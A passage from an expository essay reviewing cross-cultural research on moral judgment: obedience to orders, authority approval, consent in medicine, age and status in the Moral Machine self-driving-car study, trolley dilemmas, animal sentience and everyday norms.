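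People within one country also disagree about whether orders excuse. Hamilton had earlier studied American opinion about William Calley, an army lieutenant who followed illegal orders to kill civilians in Vietnam. Americans with more education and higher incomes judged him more harshly. They were more likely to believe that individuals are responsible for their actions whatever the circumstances, while people of lower status more often thought that doing one's duty removes responsibility for the consequences.

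### When the subordinate decides

A manager usually has more influence over what happens than a technician does, so people might blame managers for their influence rather than their position. In *A new look at the attribution of moral responsibility*, Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018) tried to separate these explanations in an experiment with 209 participants recruited online. A manager and a technician discuss a cheap spare part that will save money but increase emissions, and both say they don't care about the environment. In one version the manager decides to install it, and in the other he leaves the decision to the technician.

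When the technician decided, participants thought the two men had contributed about equally to the harm. They still blamed the manager more than the technician, and as much as they did when the manager made the decision himself. This supports the view that his role sets a higher standard. But he could presumably have overruled the technician, so participants may have blamed him for failing to use his authority. In another version, the new part reduced emissions, and participants praised the technician more than the manager. This may be because people expect a manager to look after the environment and so give him little credit for doing it.

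An earlier study by Kaspar and colleagues found the same pattern of praise and blame in Germany and the United Arab Emirates. *With great(er) power comes great(er) responsibility* (Willemsen and Newen, 2025) extended the research to five countries: China, Germany, Poland, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. In all of them, participants blamed the higher-ranking of two people more for a joint decision, but the size of the difference depended on each culture's attitudes to hierarchy. None of these studies included Japan. They also concerned joint decisions rather than orders to do wrong, so they cannot show whether obedience excuses a subordinate more in Japan than in the United States.

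## Whose consent makes a difference?

The man would have done the trader no wrong if she had asked him to smash her pots because she was giving up the business. Few facts change a judgment as completely as the owner's consent. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, point out that consent distinguishes a purchase from a theft and a medical examination from an assault. They also cite research in which children as young as three assumed that whoever allows or forbids others to use an object owns it.

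Societies could still disagree about whether consent matters for some acts, such as helping a dying patient to end her life. They could disagree about whose consent counts, for example if the trader's husband or the village headman gave permission but she didn't. They could also disagree about what makes consent valid, for example if she agreed only because the man lied and said the pots were cracked.

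### When an authority approves

In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015), Fessler, Barrett and colleagues tested whether people condemn a wrong less when a local authority approves of it. They interviewed 237 adults in California, Storozhnitsa and five of the small-scale societies from the ten-society study. In each of seven stories, a man plainly wrongs someone, such as by robbing a stranger, beating his wife without provocation, or bribing a witness so that an innocent person is punished. Participants rated the act from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again, supposing that an authority had said it was "not bad", that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened far away in another society.

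The authority's approval made ratings significantly milder in four of the seven societies, and the other three showed non-significant trends in the same direction. Distance in time and distance in space each made ratings milder in all seven. The Ukrainian villagers softened their judgments a great deal for all three reasons. The Yasawans softened theirs much less, and only for distance, while the Californians were in the middle.

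Fessler and his co-authors had predicted this on evolutionary grounds. Condemning a wrongdoer can earn someone a good reputation, but mostly among neighbours, so people should be less troubled by distant wrongs and by wrongs that local leaders tolerate. The psychologist Elliot Turiel's theory instead predicts that adults everywhere think rules about harm and rights apply in all places, whatever an authority says.

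In *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, Piazza and Sousa (2016) reanalysed the data and defended a version of Turiel's view. The table, calculated from their percentages, shows whether responses that at first condemned the act changed after the authority approved it.

| Society | Condemned it less | Stopped condemning it |
|---|---|---|
| Tsimane | 31% | 12% |
| Shuar | 20% | 6% |
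| Karo Batak | 30% | 4% |
| Storozhnitsa | 31% | 2% |
| Sursurunga | 17% | 4% |
| Yasawa | 25% | 13% |
| California | 19% | 14% |

Most responses in every society did not soften when the authority approved. In Storozhnitsa, nearly all of those that did soften still called the act bad. Californian responses softened less often, but about three-quarters of those that did no longer condemned the act. Only 30 to 50 people took part in each society, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Piazza and Sousa add that some participants may have supposed that the authority knew something they didn't, such as why the man hit his wife. If so, they changed their minds about the facts.

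In reply, Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, say they never predicted that most people would change their verdict, only that condemnation would tend to weaken. By their count, more than four times as many participants softened their judgment as hardened it after the authority's approval. When they reduced the ratings to "bad" and "not bad", their overall result held in six of the seven societies. This is good evidence that an authority's approval, or what people infer from it, has some effect on moral judgments, though people clearly seldom think it excuses an obvious injustice.

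The study is weaker evidence about consent, although it calls the authority's approval "authority consent". The authority gives an opinion of the act rather than permission for it, and the robbed stranger and the beaten wife never agree to anything. People also judged a theft that happened long ago more mildly than one that happened yesterday, although the victim had consented to neither. Milder judgments after an authority approves therefore don't show that people think he can consent on the victim's behalf.

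Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, repeated the test with 52 people in Seoul and 69 in Los Angeles. They left out one of the seven stories, which was about rape, and used a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 9 (extremely good). The average rating started at about 2 in both cities, and the table shows how much it rose.

| Change in the story | Los Angeles | Seoul |
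|---|---|---|
| Community leaders say such acts are "not bad" | +0.45 | +0.37 |
| It happens in a distant society | +0.25 | +0.60 |
| It happened in the distant past | +0.33 | +0.63 |

Distance had a significantly larger effect in Seoul, but the leaders' approval had about the same effect in both cities. Holbrook and colleagues had tentatively expected all three changes to matter more in Seoul, because earlier research suggested that East Asians pay more attention to the circumstances of an act. On a nine-point scale where 9 meant that the situation had completely caused the wrong, their participants averaged 7.06 in Seoul and 3.40 in Los Angeles. This large difference in how people explained wrongdoing did not predict how much weight they gave to an authority's approval, which is a good reason not to guess a society's views on consent from how collectivist it is.

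### Who should hear that a patient is dying?

Medicine provides more direct evidence about whose consent counts, because the patient, her relatives and her doctor may each claim the right to make the same decision. For *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over at senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. They asked about a patient with incurable cancer that had spread.

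| Who agreed that the patient should… | European American | African American | Mexican American | Korean American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn that it is cancer | 87% | 88% | 65% | 47% |
| Learn that she will probably die | 69% | 63% | 48% | 35% |
| Decide about life support | 65% | 60% | 41% | 28% |

At least 90 per cent of every group wanted the doctor to tell the family the news, so the groups disagreed only about whether to tell the patient too. Fifty-seven per cent of Korean Americans and 45 per cent of Mexican Americans thought the family should decide about life support.

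These figures are dated, since the youngest participants were born around 1930. Opinion already differed by age among Korean Americans and Mexican Americans, though not in the other two groups. Among Korean Americans, 25 per cent of those aged 81 or over wanted the patient to learn the diagnosis, compared with 52 per cent of younger ones. Among Mexican Americans, the figures were 45 and 69 per cent. American doctors had changed their practice even faster. Blackhall and colleagues cite surveys in which 90 per cent of doctors in 1961 did not tell patients they had cancer, while 97 per cent in 1979 had a policy of telling them.

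People can also want a patient to know her diagnosis without wanting her to make the decisions about life support. Mexican Americans who used more English and mixed more with English speakers were more likely than other Mexican Americans to want the patient told (83 per cent against 60 per cent), but the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they wanted her to decide about life support (36 per cent against 42 per cent).

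People who say that the family should decide may think that the choice belongs to the patient but that most patients would rather leave it to their relatives, or they may think that it belongs to the family, whatever the patient wants. Blackhall and colleagues recommend that doctors ask patients whether they want to be informed and involved or would prefer their families to handle such matters. This suits people who hold the first view, because the family then decides with the patient's consent. A son who holds the second view might object to the doctor asking his mother at all.

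More recent research suggests that patients often want to know more than their relatives assume. *I want to live, but …*, a 2022 study of people with advanced cancer in India, reports that families there often withhold the diagnosis because they believe the truth would destroy the patient's hope and will to live. But it cites a survey of 300 patients at one Indian cancer centre, 94 per cent of whom wanted details of their diagnosis and treatment. It also cites a South Indian study that found anxiety and depression equally common among patients who knew their diagnosis and those who didn't. This is some evidence against the families' belief, although the comparison would be misleading if families mainly told the patients they thought could bear it.

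Answers also depend on what the news is. In 2026, *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis* reported that 90.5 per cent of participants in Saudi Arabia favoured telling a patient plainly that she had cancer. Far fewer favoured telling her that the outlook was bad: 36.3 per cent of patients and their families, 25.3 per cent of the general public and 6.7 per cent of healthcare professionals. A 2021 survey, *Preferences of the Saudi Population in Breaking Bad Medical News*, asked participants about their own relatives. About 23 per cent preferred to withhold a diagnosis of cancer and 31 per cent a diagnosis of incurable disease. For comparison, it cites a study in Togo in which 52 per cent preferred not to tell a mentally competent 70-year-old woman her diagnosis.

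Families may also control how a patient learns her diagnosis without trying to hide it from her permanently. *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients* (2026) draws on interviews with 41 relatives of cancer patients in China. Families made decisions together, negotiated with the medical staff, broke the news themselves and adjusted what they said as treatment went on. A survey that offers only "tell her" and "don't tell her" would miss this. The interviews can't show whether the patients agreed to the arrangement, because only relatives took part.

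The closest thing to a measurement of how much a patient's own wishes count comes from research on physician-assisted suicide. Researchers in several countries asked people to judge stories in which they varied the patient's age, her type of suffering, how curable her illness was and whether she had asked to die. *Romanian Lay People’s and Health Professionals’ Views* summarises the results:

| Country | What determined whether it was acceptable |
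|---|---|
| France | For the majority, whether the patient had clearly and repeatedly asked for it |
| India | Mainly the patient's age, with more acceptance for older patients |
| Togo | How curable the illness was played an important role |
| Kuwait | Nothing, because the majority thought it was never acceptable |

A French and an Indian participant could both approve of the death of a 90-year-old woman who has asked for it several times, yet disagree about what made it acceptable. The patient's request may still have mattered to the Indian participants without being the main factor. The Kuwaiti result shows only that a request can't make this act acceptable to the Kuwaiti participants. People who reject assisted suicide in all circumstances may still insist that a surgeon get the patient's permission before an ordinary operation.

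### What makes a "yes" count?

Most philosophers and lawyers think that agreement is not valid consent if the person was coerced, severely drunk or too young. The usual explanation is that consent must be autonomous, which could mean either that the person can decide rationally by her own values, or that she actually does so. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers tested which of these matters to ordinary people, in an experiment with 364 participants recruited online. In one story, a doctor offers Marvin optional ankle surgery. Marvin agrees either after thinking it over carefully, without thinking although he is fully able to, or without being able to weigh such a choice.

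Participants were less likely to accept Marvin's consent as valid when he was incapable of weighing the choice. When he was capable but didn't bother, they accepted it as readily as when he thought it over. The same was true of consent to sex and to a police search. In Dancy's terms, the capacity to decide is an enabler, but using that capacity is not. Deciding carelessly did seem to affect whether people judged it wrong to go ahead, so a researcher who asked only about wrongness could draw the wrong conclusion about consent.

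Ordinary people also count some agreements as consent that philosophers and lawyers do not. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) found that participants tended to think people had consented even when someone had lied to get their agreement. One lie was a sexual partner's denial that he had HIV.

Some lies do seem to defeat consent, and one explanation is that they concern the essence of what the person agrees to. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) describes how Sommers tested this. A customer is buying an item mainly to earn reward points for a trip, and plans to give it to charity. The clerk lies either about what the item is, calling a camera a bicycle, or about whether it earns points. The lie about the points matters more to this customer, but the lie about what the item is concerns the essence of the purchase. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) points out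 that the explanation is circular unless researchers can identify the essence of an act without first asking which lies defeat consent to it.

Leaving information out can also make people judge consent less valid. *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* reports a 2026 experiment in which participants rated the validity of a donor's consent to give her frozen eggs to research. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.87 when she had received no information about the research, 5.79 when the information was broad and 6.49 when it was specific.

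None of these experiments on valid consent compared cultures, and direct comparisons are scarce. The nearest is probably *Does It Matter What People Lie About?* (2025), in which Jung, Krebs and Leszczyńska asked people in Germany, Italy and the United States about lies told while negotiating a contract. All three countries are Western. Participants were asked whether the lie was wrong and whether the deceived person should be able to cancel the contract. Their answers don't show whether they thought she had consented, because someone might allow her to cancel as a remedy for the lie and still think that she had.

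Family pressure is the most obvious place to look for cultural differences, but there seem to be no cross-cultural experiments on it. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers deliberately left outside pressure out of their stories. Philosophers disagree about whether such pressure makes consent invalid. In *Consenting under Coercion*, Bajaj and Tomlin (2023) say everyone agrees that consent is invalid when the person who receives it made the threat. Several philosophers argue that consent can be fully valid when someone else made the threat, but Bajaj and Tomlin propose that it is only partly valid. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes a surgeon who knows that a patient signed the consent form only because her family threatened to cut her off, and argues that the surgeon would be wrong to operate.

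A cross-cultural experiment could use three versions of that case. In the first, the patient agrees freely. In the second, she agrees because of her family's threat. In the third, she refuses and her family agrees for her. If people in some society accepted the operation in the second version but rejected it in the third, they would think her agreement was necessary but her family could pressure her into it. If they accepted it in all three, they would think the family's consent was enough. The story would have to make clear whether the surgeon knew about the threat, since participants might otherwise assume he didn't and excuse him.

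## Do age and social standing count?

Age can excuse a wrongdoer, give others a reason to protect someone, or confer authority, and a society may give it a lot of weight in one of these ways and none in another. If a six-year-old girl knocks over a trader's stall, people will probably blame her less than they would blame a man of forty. If the stall catches fire with both of them behind it, rescuers may go to the girl first. If traders argue about who should pay for the damage, they may accept an old woman's ruling because she is old. Social standing can also matter in different ways. Rank in a company changes how much blame people assign, and standing could also affect whose life they would save.

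### Excusing children and people in distress

In *Culture, Context, and the Development of Moral Accountability Judgments* (1993), Bersoff and Miller asked 180 people in India and the United States whether wrongdoers were accountable for their actions. Indians were more likely than Americans to absolve young children and people who had acted under emotional duress, meaning strong emotion rather than a threat from someone else.

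This complicates the claim that people outside the West pay little attention to a wrongdoer's state of mind. The evidence for that claim mostly concerns accidents, in which the person meant no harm. A small child who smashes a pot in a rage means to smash it but lacks understanding or self-control, and a study that varies only intent can't show whether people make allowances for that. In Bersoff and Miller's study, the Americans made fewer allowances.

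The result for emotional duress is more informative than the one for age. People can see that a wrongdoer is six years old, so they could excuse her by following a rule about age, without thinking about her mind. The Yasawans may likewise have accepted self-defence because an attacker is visible. Excusing someone for being distraught, however, usually requires thinking about how he felt. But India does not represent every non-Western society. Indo-Fijians also gave intent more weight than North Americans did, while people in Yasawa did not even accept insanity as an excuse.

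Some of the difference may come from factual beliefs. An Indian and an American could agree that children are not to blame for what they don't understand, but disagree about the age at which children start to understand.

### Whom should a self-driving car spare?

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) is the largest study of age as a reason to save someone. It analysed almost 40 million decisions made on a website by people from 233 countries and territories. Participants saw pictures of a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should kill. In one dilemma, the car can either stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, who are a man, a woman and a boy.

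The website presented dilemmas in sets of thirteen. One was entirely random, and the other twelve included two for each of six comparisons: young or old, high or low status, female or male, fit or unfit, human or pet, and more or fewer lives. The software also randomly varied who would die if the car stayed on course, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

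Because these other features varied at random, they do not systematically favour the young or the old. The weight of age is therefore a simple difference between two probabilities, averaged over everything else:

weight of age = P(spared if young) − P(spared if old)

Statisticians call this the average marginal component effect, and for age it was 0.49. Because one group always survives, the two probabilities add up to 1, so visitors spared the young about three times in four. Someone who ignored age and always kept the car on course would, on average, have a weight of zero.

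Only the preferences for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer were comparably strong to the preference for sparing the young over the old. When Awad and colleagues ranked the individual characters, the elderly man and woman came below every other human except the criminal. Older participants also favoured the young, so self-interest does not explain the preference.

The forced choice has one advantage over the rating scales in most vignette studies. Because participants must save exactly one group, countries can differ only in the weights they give to the features, not in how harsh or mild they are overall.

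### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues calculated the weights separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 participants, then grouped countries with similar weights into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries, and the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French ties.

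The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. The preference for high-status people, such as executives over homeless people, followed the same pattern. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists the project's scores for four countries. Scores range from 0 for the country with the weakest preference among the 117 ranked to 1 for the country with the strongest.

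| Country | Sparing the young | Sparing people of higher status |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| United States | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Japan | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| China | 0.10 | 0.43 |

The weight of age was well above zero in all 130 countries, which means that each favoured the young, though the strength of this preference differed between clusters. China's score of 0.10 shows one of the weakest preferences for the young, not a preference for the old. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* is therefore wrong to describe the trend in Asian cultures as "reversed".

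Translation probably did not create the clusters, because they also appeared among participants who looked only at the pictures. Careless clicking is not a good explanation either, because it would have shrunk all of a country's weights, but the preference for pedestrians crossing legally was about equally strong in all three clusters.

The sample is a bigger worry because participants chose to visit the website, and most were young, male and university-educated. Such people are probably less typical of Pakistan than of the United States, so the study's estimate of how much the two populations differ may be wrong.

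Participants in countries with more economic inequality treated high- and low-status characters less equally. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may shape people's moral preferences, or that egalitarian norms may reduce both economic inequality and the unequal treatment of characters.

### Can people say that age should not count?

A fact can change someone's choice even if she doesn't think it should. The website gave participants no way to say that age or status should be ignored. But a German ethics commission took that position in its 2017 guidelines for self-driving cars, which prohibit any distinction based on personal features.

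*Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested whether this omission mattered by asking 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program self-driving cars. About half had to choose, for example, between killing children to save elderly people and the reverse. The others could also choose to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally". When the choice was between men and women, 87.7 per cent of those forced to choose saved women, but 97.9 per cent of those offered equal treatment chose it. For age, 77.3 per cent chose equal treatment. A forced choice can therefore show that most people lean the same way, even if hardly any of them want a car to act on that preference.

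Bigman and Gray also imagine a version of the website that made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody should conclude from them that the public wants racist cars.

In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the original researchers accepted that participants could not state a preference for equality. But each dilemma varied at least two features, so anyone who objected to considering age could have decided by another feature. If millions had done so, age would have had no effect on the results.

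They also thought that Bigman and Gray's wording favoured equal treatment. The first two options mention killing and the third does not, though it could equally well have read "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray tried a more neutral version in a second study, where the car decided whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. Some of that drop may be due to the change in participants, since the second study used an American online panel instead of the more representative samples in the first.

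The best evidence in the reply comes from a page that visitors to the original website could open after finishing their dilemmas. It had a slider for each of the nine features, which visitors could set to the middle to value both groups equally, and 585,531 visitors moved at least one. The middle was the most common position for status, so the preference for executives disappeared once people could choose to value both groups equally. Most people still favoured the young. Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced its final position, but the results were similar among visitors who had moved that slider.

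"Equal treatment" also doesn't specify what the car should do. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) gave 102 participants specific rules that ignore who the victims are: staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between the two kinds of victim. The table compares their results with those for Bigman and Gray's more neutral wording.

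| Victims differ in | Chose to ignore personal features (Bigman and Gray) | Chose a definite impartial rule (Paulo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| Status | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| Age | 61.1% | 41.2% |

Support for ignoring gender hardly depends on the method, while support for ignoring age ranges from 41 to 77 per cent across the three versions. Bigman and Gray's objection therefore succeeds for gender and largely for status, but a substantial preference for the young remains. The newer study's figure for status may understate support for equality, because participants chose between a doctor and a homeless person, and some may have saved the doctor for the sake of future patients.

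Apart from Britain, these experiments provide little evidence about other countries, and Bigman and Gray acknowledge that preferences for equality may vary between cultures. *Delegating Moral Dilemmas in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports an experiment in China in which participants could hand the decision to someone else. Most did so when the option was available, but having it did not significantly change how they weighed one feature against another. This is only indirectly relevant, because someone who hands over a painful choice may still think that age should count in it.

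### Ventilators in twenty countries

*Polarized Citizen Preferences for the Ethical Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources* (Awad, Bago and colleagues, 2022) is the closest thing to a cross-cultural test in which people could reject age as a factor. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers asked how doctors should allocate ventilators when there were too few. They surveyed representative samples of 1,000 people each in Brazil, France, Japan and the United States, and 7,599 visitors to the Moral Machine website from 20 countries.

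Participants rated five criteria from 0 (should not be considered) to 100 (should be considered): the patient's chance of recovery, age, likely quality of life, and past and future contributions to fighting the virus, for example as a health worker. They also rated first come, first served and a lottery, two methods that ignore such differences. The researchers counted a participant as accepting a criterion if they rated it above both methods.

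In all four representative samples, the largest group (23 to 35 per cent) accepted none of the criteria, and the second largest (12 to 23 per cent) accepted all five. The same two groups were the largest in each of the 20 countries on the website. The researchers had picked Brazil, France, Japan and the United States because their citizens had given very different answers to earlier moral dilemmas, but people within each country still disagreed about whether a patient's age should count at all.

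The survey does not show that age has the same weight everywhere, since the sizes of the two groups varied between countries. It also described the age criterion as "how many years of life they're likely to have after the illness", which is only one reason to favour the young. Another is the thought that a child has not yet had her share of life. Two societies could both put children first and still disagree about a child with a fatal disease, who has few years left.

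People who wanted to ignore patients' characteristics seldom wanted a lottery. In the representative samples, "first come, first served" had average ratings of 50 to 66, compared with 13 to 19 for the lottery. Paulo and colleagues similarly found that staying on course was the most popular impartial rule for cars.

The results for social standing fit the slider data. There was little support for giving health workers priority, and even less for considering whether patients could pay. Few people defend wealth as a reason to save someone, though people may save an executive when a website makes them choose.

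### Respect for elders

Awad and colleagues found that the preference for sparing the young was weaker in collectivist countries, and they point out that these cultures emphasise the respect due to older people. On this explanation, people in these cultures also treat the authority that comes with age as a reason to save older people.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. If Eastern participants were simply more deferential to people of high standing, they should also have favoured executives more strongly, but they favoured them less. Respect for elders may be separate from respect for wealth. Respecting elders also does not necessarily affect whose life people would save. A man might obey his grandmother in everything and still rescue his daughter first from a fire.

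Authority has limits even where children owe their elders great respect. Science News' *Morality Play* describes research by the psychologist Charles Helwig on how children judge parents' discipline. In one story, Xiaoming pushes another child, and his mother says she loves him less for it. A boy from a Chinese village predicted that Xiaoming would "weep painfully in a corner" and be sadder in future, even if he behaved better. Other children in rural China, and city children in China and Canada, generally agreed with him.

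Helwig concludes that concerns children share everywhere, such as disapproval of harming others, shape moral development far more than cultural values do. The evidence about authority is narrower than this conclusion because it concerns parents, whose authority may come from being parents rather than from being older. A child who thinks his mother's words are cruel may also still think he has to obey her.

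## Which facts count nearly everywhere?

As with intent, the claim that a fact counts everywhere can be weak (every society gives it some weight) or strong (all societies give it about the same weight). The evidence on self-defence, necessity and a potential victim's youth mostly supports the weak claim. Few studies have enough participants to test the strong claim.

### Killing one person to save five

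In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. A bystander can pull a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead. In another version, he can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Acting kills one person and saves five in both versions, but people find the push harder to accept.

One difference is that the bystander kills the large man as a means of saving the five. He needs the man's body to stop the trolley, whereas diverting the trolley would save the five even if the side track were empty. According to the doctrine of double effect, a harm that would be wrong as a means may be permissible as a side effect. Under the doctrine, it is wrong to bomb civilians to end a war, but it can be permissible to bomb a weapons factory when civilians nearby will die. The other difference is that the bystander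 uses personal force, killing the large man with his own muscles.

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, tested the two facts separately by repeating American experiments from 2009 with 27,502 people in 45 countries. They measured how much force mattered by comparing a bystander who pushes the man off the bridge with a pole and one who flips a switch that drops him through a trapdoor. They measured how much using someone as a means mattered by comparing the trapdoor case with the one in which a lever diverts the trolley onto a side track. Participants rated how acceptable the act was from 1 to 9, then judged a parallel story about a speedboat and people drowning.

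The table shows how many points each fact took off the rating in the Eastern, Southern and Western clusters from the Moral Machine experiment.

| Fact | Story | Eastern | Southern | Western |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal force | Trolley | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Personal force | Speedboat | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Death as a means | Trolley | 0.91 | 1.34 | 1.33 |
| Death as a means | Speedboat | 1.03 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
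| Extra effect of both together | Trolley | 0.85 | 1.39 | 1.17 |
| Extra effect of both together | Speedboat | −0.04 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

There was strong evidence in all three clusters and both stories that force matters and that using someone as a means matters. The weights were also fairly similar across clusters, especially for force in the speedboat story. Intent, in the ten-society study's sense, does not vary here because the bystander always knows that someone will die.

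The last two rows concern whether the effects of the facts simply add up. To test this, Bago and colleagues used two more kinds of story. In one, the victim's body stops the trolley but nobody pushes him. In the other, the bystander knocks a man off a bridge while running to a switch. In the West, using force on someone as a means lowered ratings by more than the sum of the two separate effects. In the South, the evidence for this was strong only in the trolley story, and in the East it was inconclusive in both.

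This doesn't show that people in the East combine the two facts differently. Bago and colleagues had calculated that they needed 1,800 usable participants per cluster for this test, but their strictest analysis of the trolley story had only 323 in the East. About 19 per cent of Eastern participants also found the material confusing, compared with 9 per cent of Western ones, which could have made the results less clear.

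The strictest analysis left out 81 per cent of participants, mostly because they already knew dilemmas of this kind. The figures in the table include those people. When they were excluded, force still mattered in every cluster, but its weight in the speedboat story ranged from 0.51 in the West to 1.18 in the East. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that these facts count in all three regions than that they count equally.

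### How much does the weight of force vary?

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed 70,000 responses from visitors to the Moral Machine website to three versions of the trolley problem. In each version, a bystander can save five workers by sacrificing one person. On average across countries, 81 per cent of respondents said the bystander should divert the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one worker. Seventy-two per cent said the bystander should divert it when the side track looped back towards the five, so that only the one worker's body would stop the trolley from killing them. Fifty-one per cent said the bystander should push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. Support for the three actions followed this order in all 42 countries.

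The gap between the side track and the loop was small and was similar across countries with many participants. The gap between the loop and the bridge was larger and varied a good deal even among those countries, so chance is unlikely to explain the variation. People everywhere seem more reluctant to push, but how much more varies by country.

Countries also differed in their verdicts on all three versions. People were more willing to sacrifice one person in countries where it is easier to make new friends and leave old ones (correlations of 0.56 to 0.67). Awad and colleagues suggest that where people can't easily replace their friends, they avoid opinions that make them look untrustworthy. This could explain why people in some countries are stricter about killing one to save five, but not why they would give more or less weight to a push.

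Bago and colleagues had expected force and the use of someone as a means to matter more in collectivist countries, but their results were inconclusive. They suggested that later research look at tightness (how strict a society's norms are and how little it tolerates people who break them). Couto, Pilati and Kakinohana (2025) did so in *Understanding How Moral Judgments Vary Across Cultures*, using 57 samples from 23 countries. People generally judged a sacrifice more favourably when it required no personal force, but this made less difference in societies that are tighter, that value mastery (ambition and control over one's surroundings), or that score high on "dynamic externality" (a belief in fate and higher powers combined with a belief that effort pays).

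These results suggest that culture affects the weight people give to force without making it irrelevant. But 23 countries are few for testing several explanations, and countries with strict norms also differ from others in wealth, religion and many other ways. Experimenters can't randomly assign the strictness of the society participants grew up in, as they can the pole or the trapdoor.

### Does it matter whether a creature can feel?

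A being's moral standing is how much its welfare matters morally. Many psychologists think people judge it mainly by sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, but most of the evidence comes from Western participants. *The relation between attributions of mental capacities and moral standing* (2026) tested the idea with 1,255 people in Brazil, India, Italy, Nigeria, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia. In every country, the moral standing people gave a being was more closely related to how sentient they thought it was than to other mental capacities they attributed to it, such as agency (the ability to find one's way in the world and in relationships).

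This agreement across six very different countries is impressive, but it is weaker evidence of moral relevance than the trolley experiments. Bago and colleagues changed a fact in the story and recorded how people's judgments changed. The six-country study compared two sets of ratings that people gave to the same beings, which could be correlated for other reasons.

Suppose a woman rates a dog high on both sentience and moral standing, a hen lower on both and an ant lowest. She may be judging moral standing by sentience, or she may be judging it by intelligence or familiarity, since she may also think the dog is the cleverest of the three and it is probably the one she knows best. *Animal Images Database*, which describes a set of photographs for research on attitudes to animals, notes that people tend to rate an animal's capacities to think and to feel similarly. When experimenters varied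 the two capacities separately, each made people more inclined to think the animal deserved moral concern.

The influence can also run the other way. The same source reports that people who want to eat an animal often deny that it can think and feel. They may first decide that a pig doesn't matter much and then conclude that it doesn't feel much, and their ratings of the two would still correlate.

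*Humans first* (Caviola et al., 2022) reports six studies in which 2,217 people chose between helping humans and helping animals. Most put humans first even when told that the animals had equal or superior mental capacities. Species therefore matters to people independently of mental capacity. A correlational study could miss this effect because people usually credit humans with the richest minds. Researchers could measure how much sentience matters to people in Nigeria or Italy by describing an unfamiliar animal and randomly varying whether it is said to feel pain.

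Even if sentience counts everywhere, people may disagree about who has it. In *Perceptions of farm animal sentience and suffering*, Mata, Jaeger and Domingues analysed 5,027 questionnaires from Brazil, China, India, Russia and the United States. In all five countries, more people agreed than disagreed that animals are sentient, but this belief was strongest in Brazil and weakest in China. A Brazilian and a Chinese participant could therefore disagree about how to treat hens while agreeing that suffering is what matters.

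### Laughing at funerals and at parties

Most moral judgments concern smaller matters than death. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports the results of the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate 15 ordinary behaviours, such as laughing, arguing, eating and kissing, are in 10 situations, including a funeral, a job interview, a library and a party. Because the situations vary, the study measures how much the setting affects people's judgments of the same behaviour.

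The situation in which a behaviour occurs matters a great deal, and in much the same way everywhere. The researchers describe norms as "varying far more across situations than across societies", and societies largely agree about which of the 150 combinations of behaviour and situation are more appropriate than others. Some societies are more permissive overall. Each society was scored on how much it puts care for individuals before loyalty, authority and purity, and the scores ran from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. The researchers estimate that a difference of that size goes with an average rating about 0.9 points higher on a six-point scale. Because this difference applies to the behaviours in general, it is mainly a difference in verdict rather than in which facts count.

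The researchers also asked why someone might disapprove of each behaviour. The main options were that it is vulgar, that it is inconsiderate or that it makes no sense. Kissing in a job interview struck people as vulgar, laughing out loud in a library as inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the cinema as senseless. When the researchers split the societies into a more individualistic half and a less individualistic half, the two halves' answers correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense.

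People who agree on what is wrong with a behaviour can still disagree about how much that matters. More individualistic societies were stricter about inconsiderate behaviour and more tolerant of vulgarity. People consider a kiss about equally vulgar wherever it happens, but whether they consider a laugh inconsiderate depends heavily on the place. As a result, the situation affected judgments more in individualistic societies, which conflicts with the common idea that people in collectivist societies pay more attention to context.

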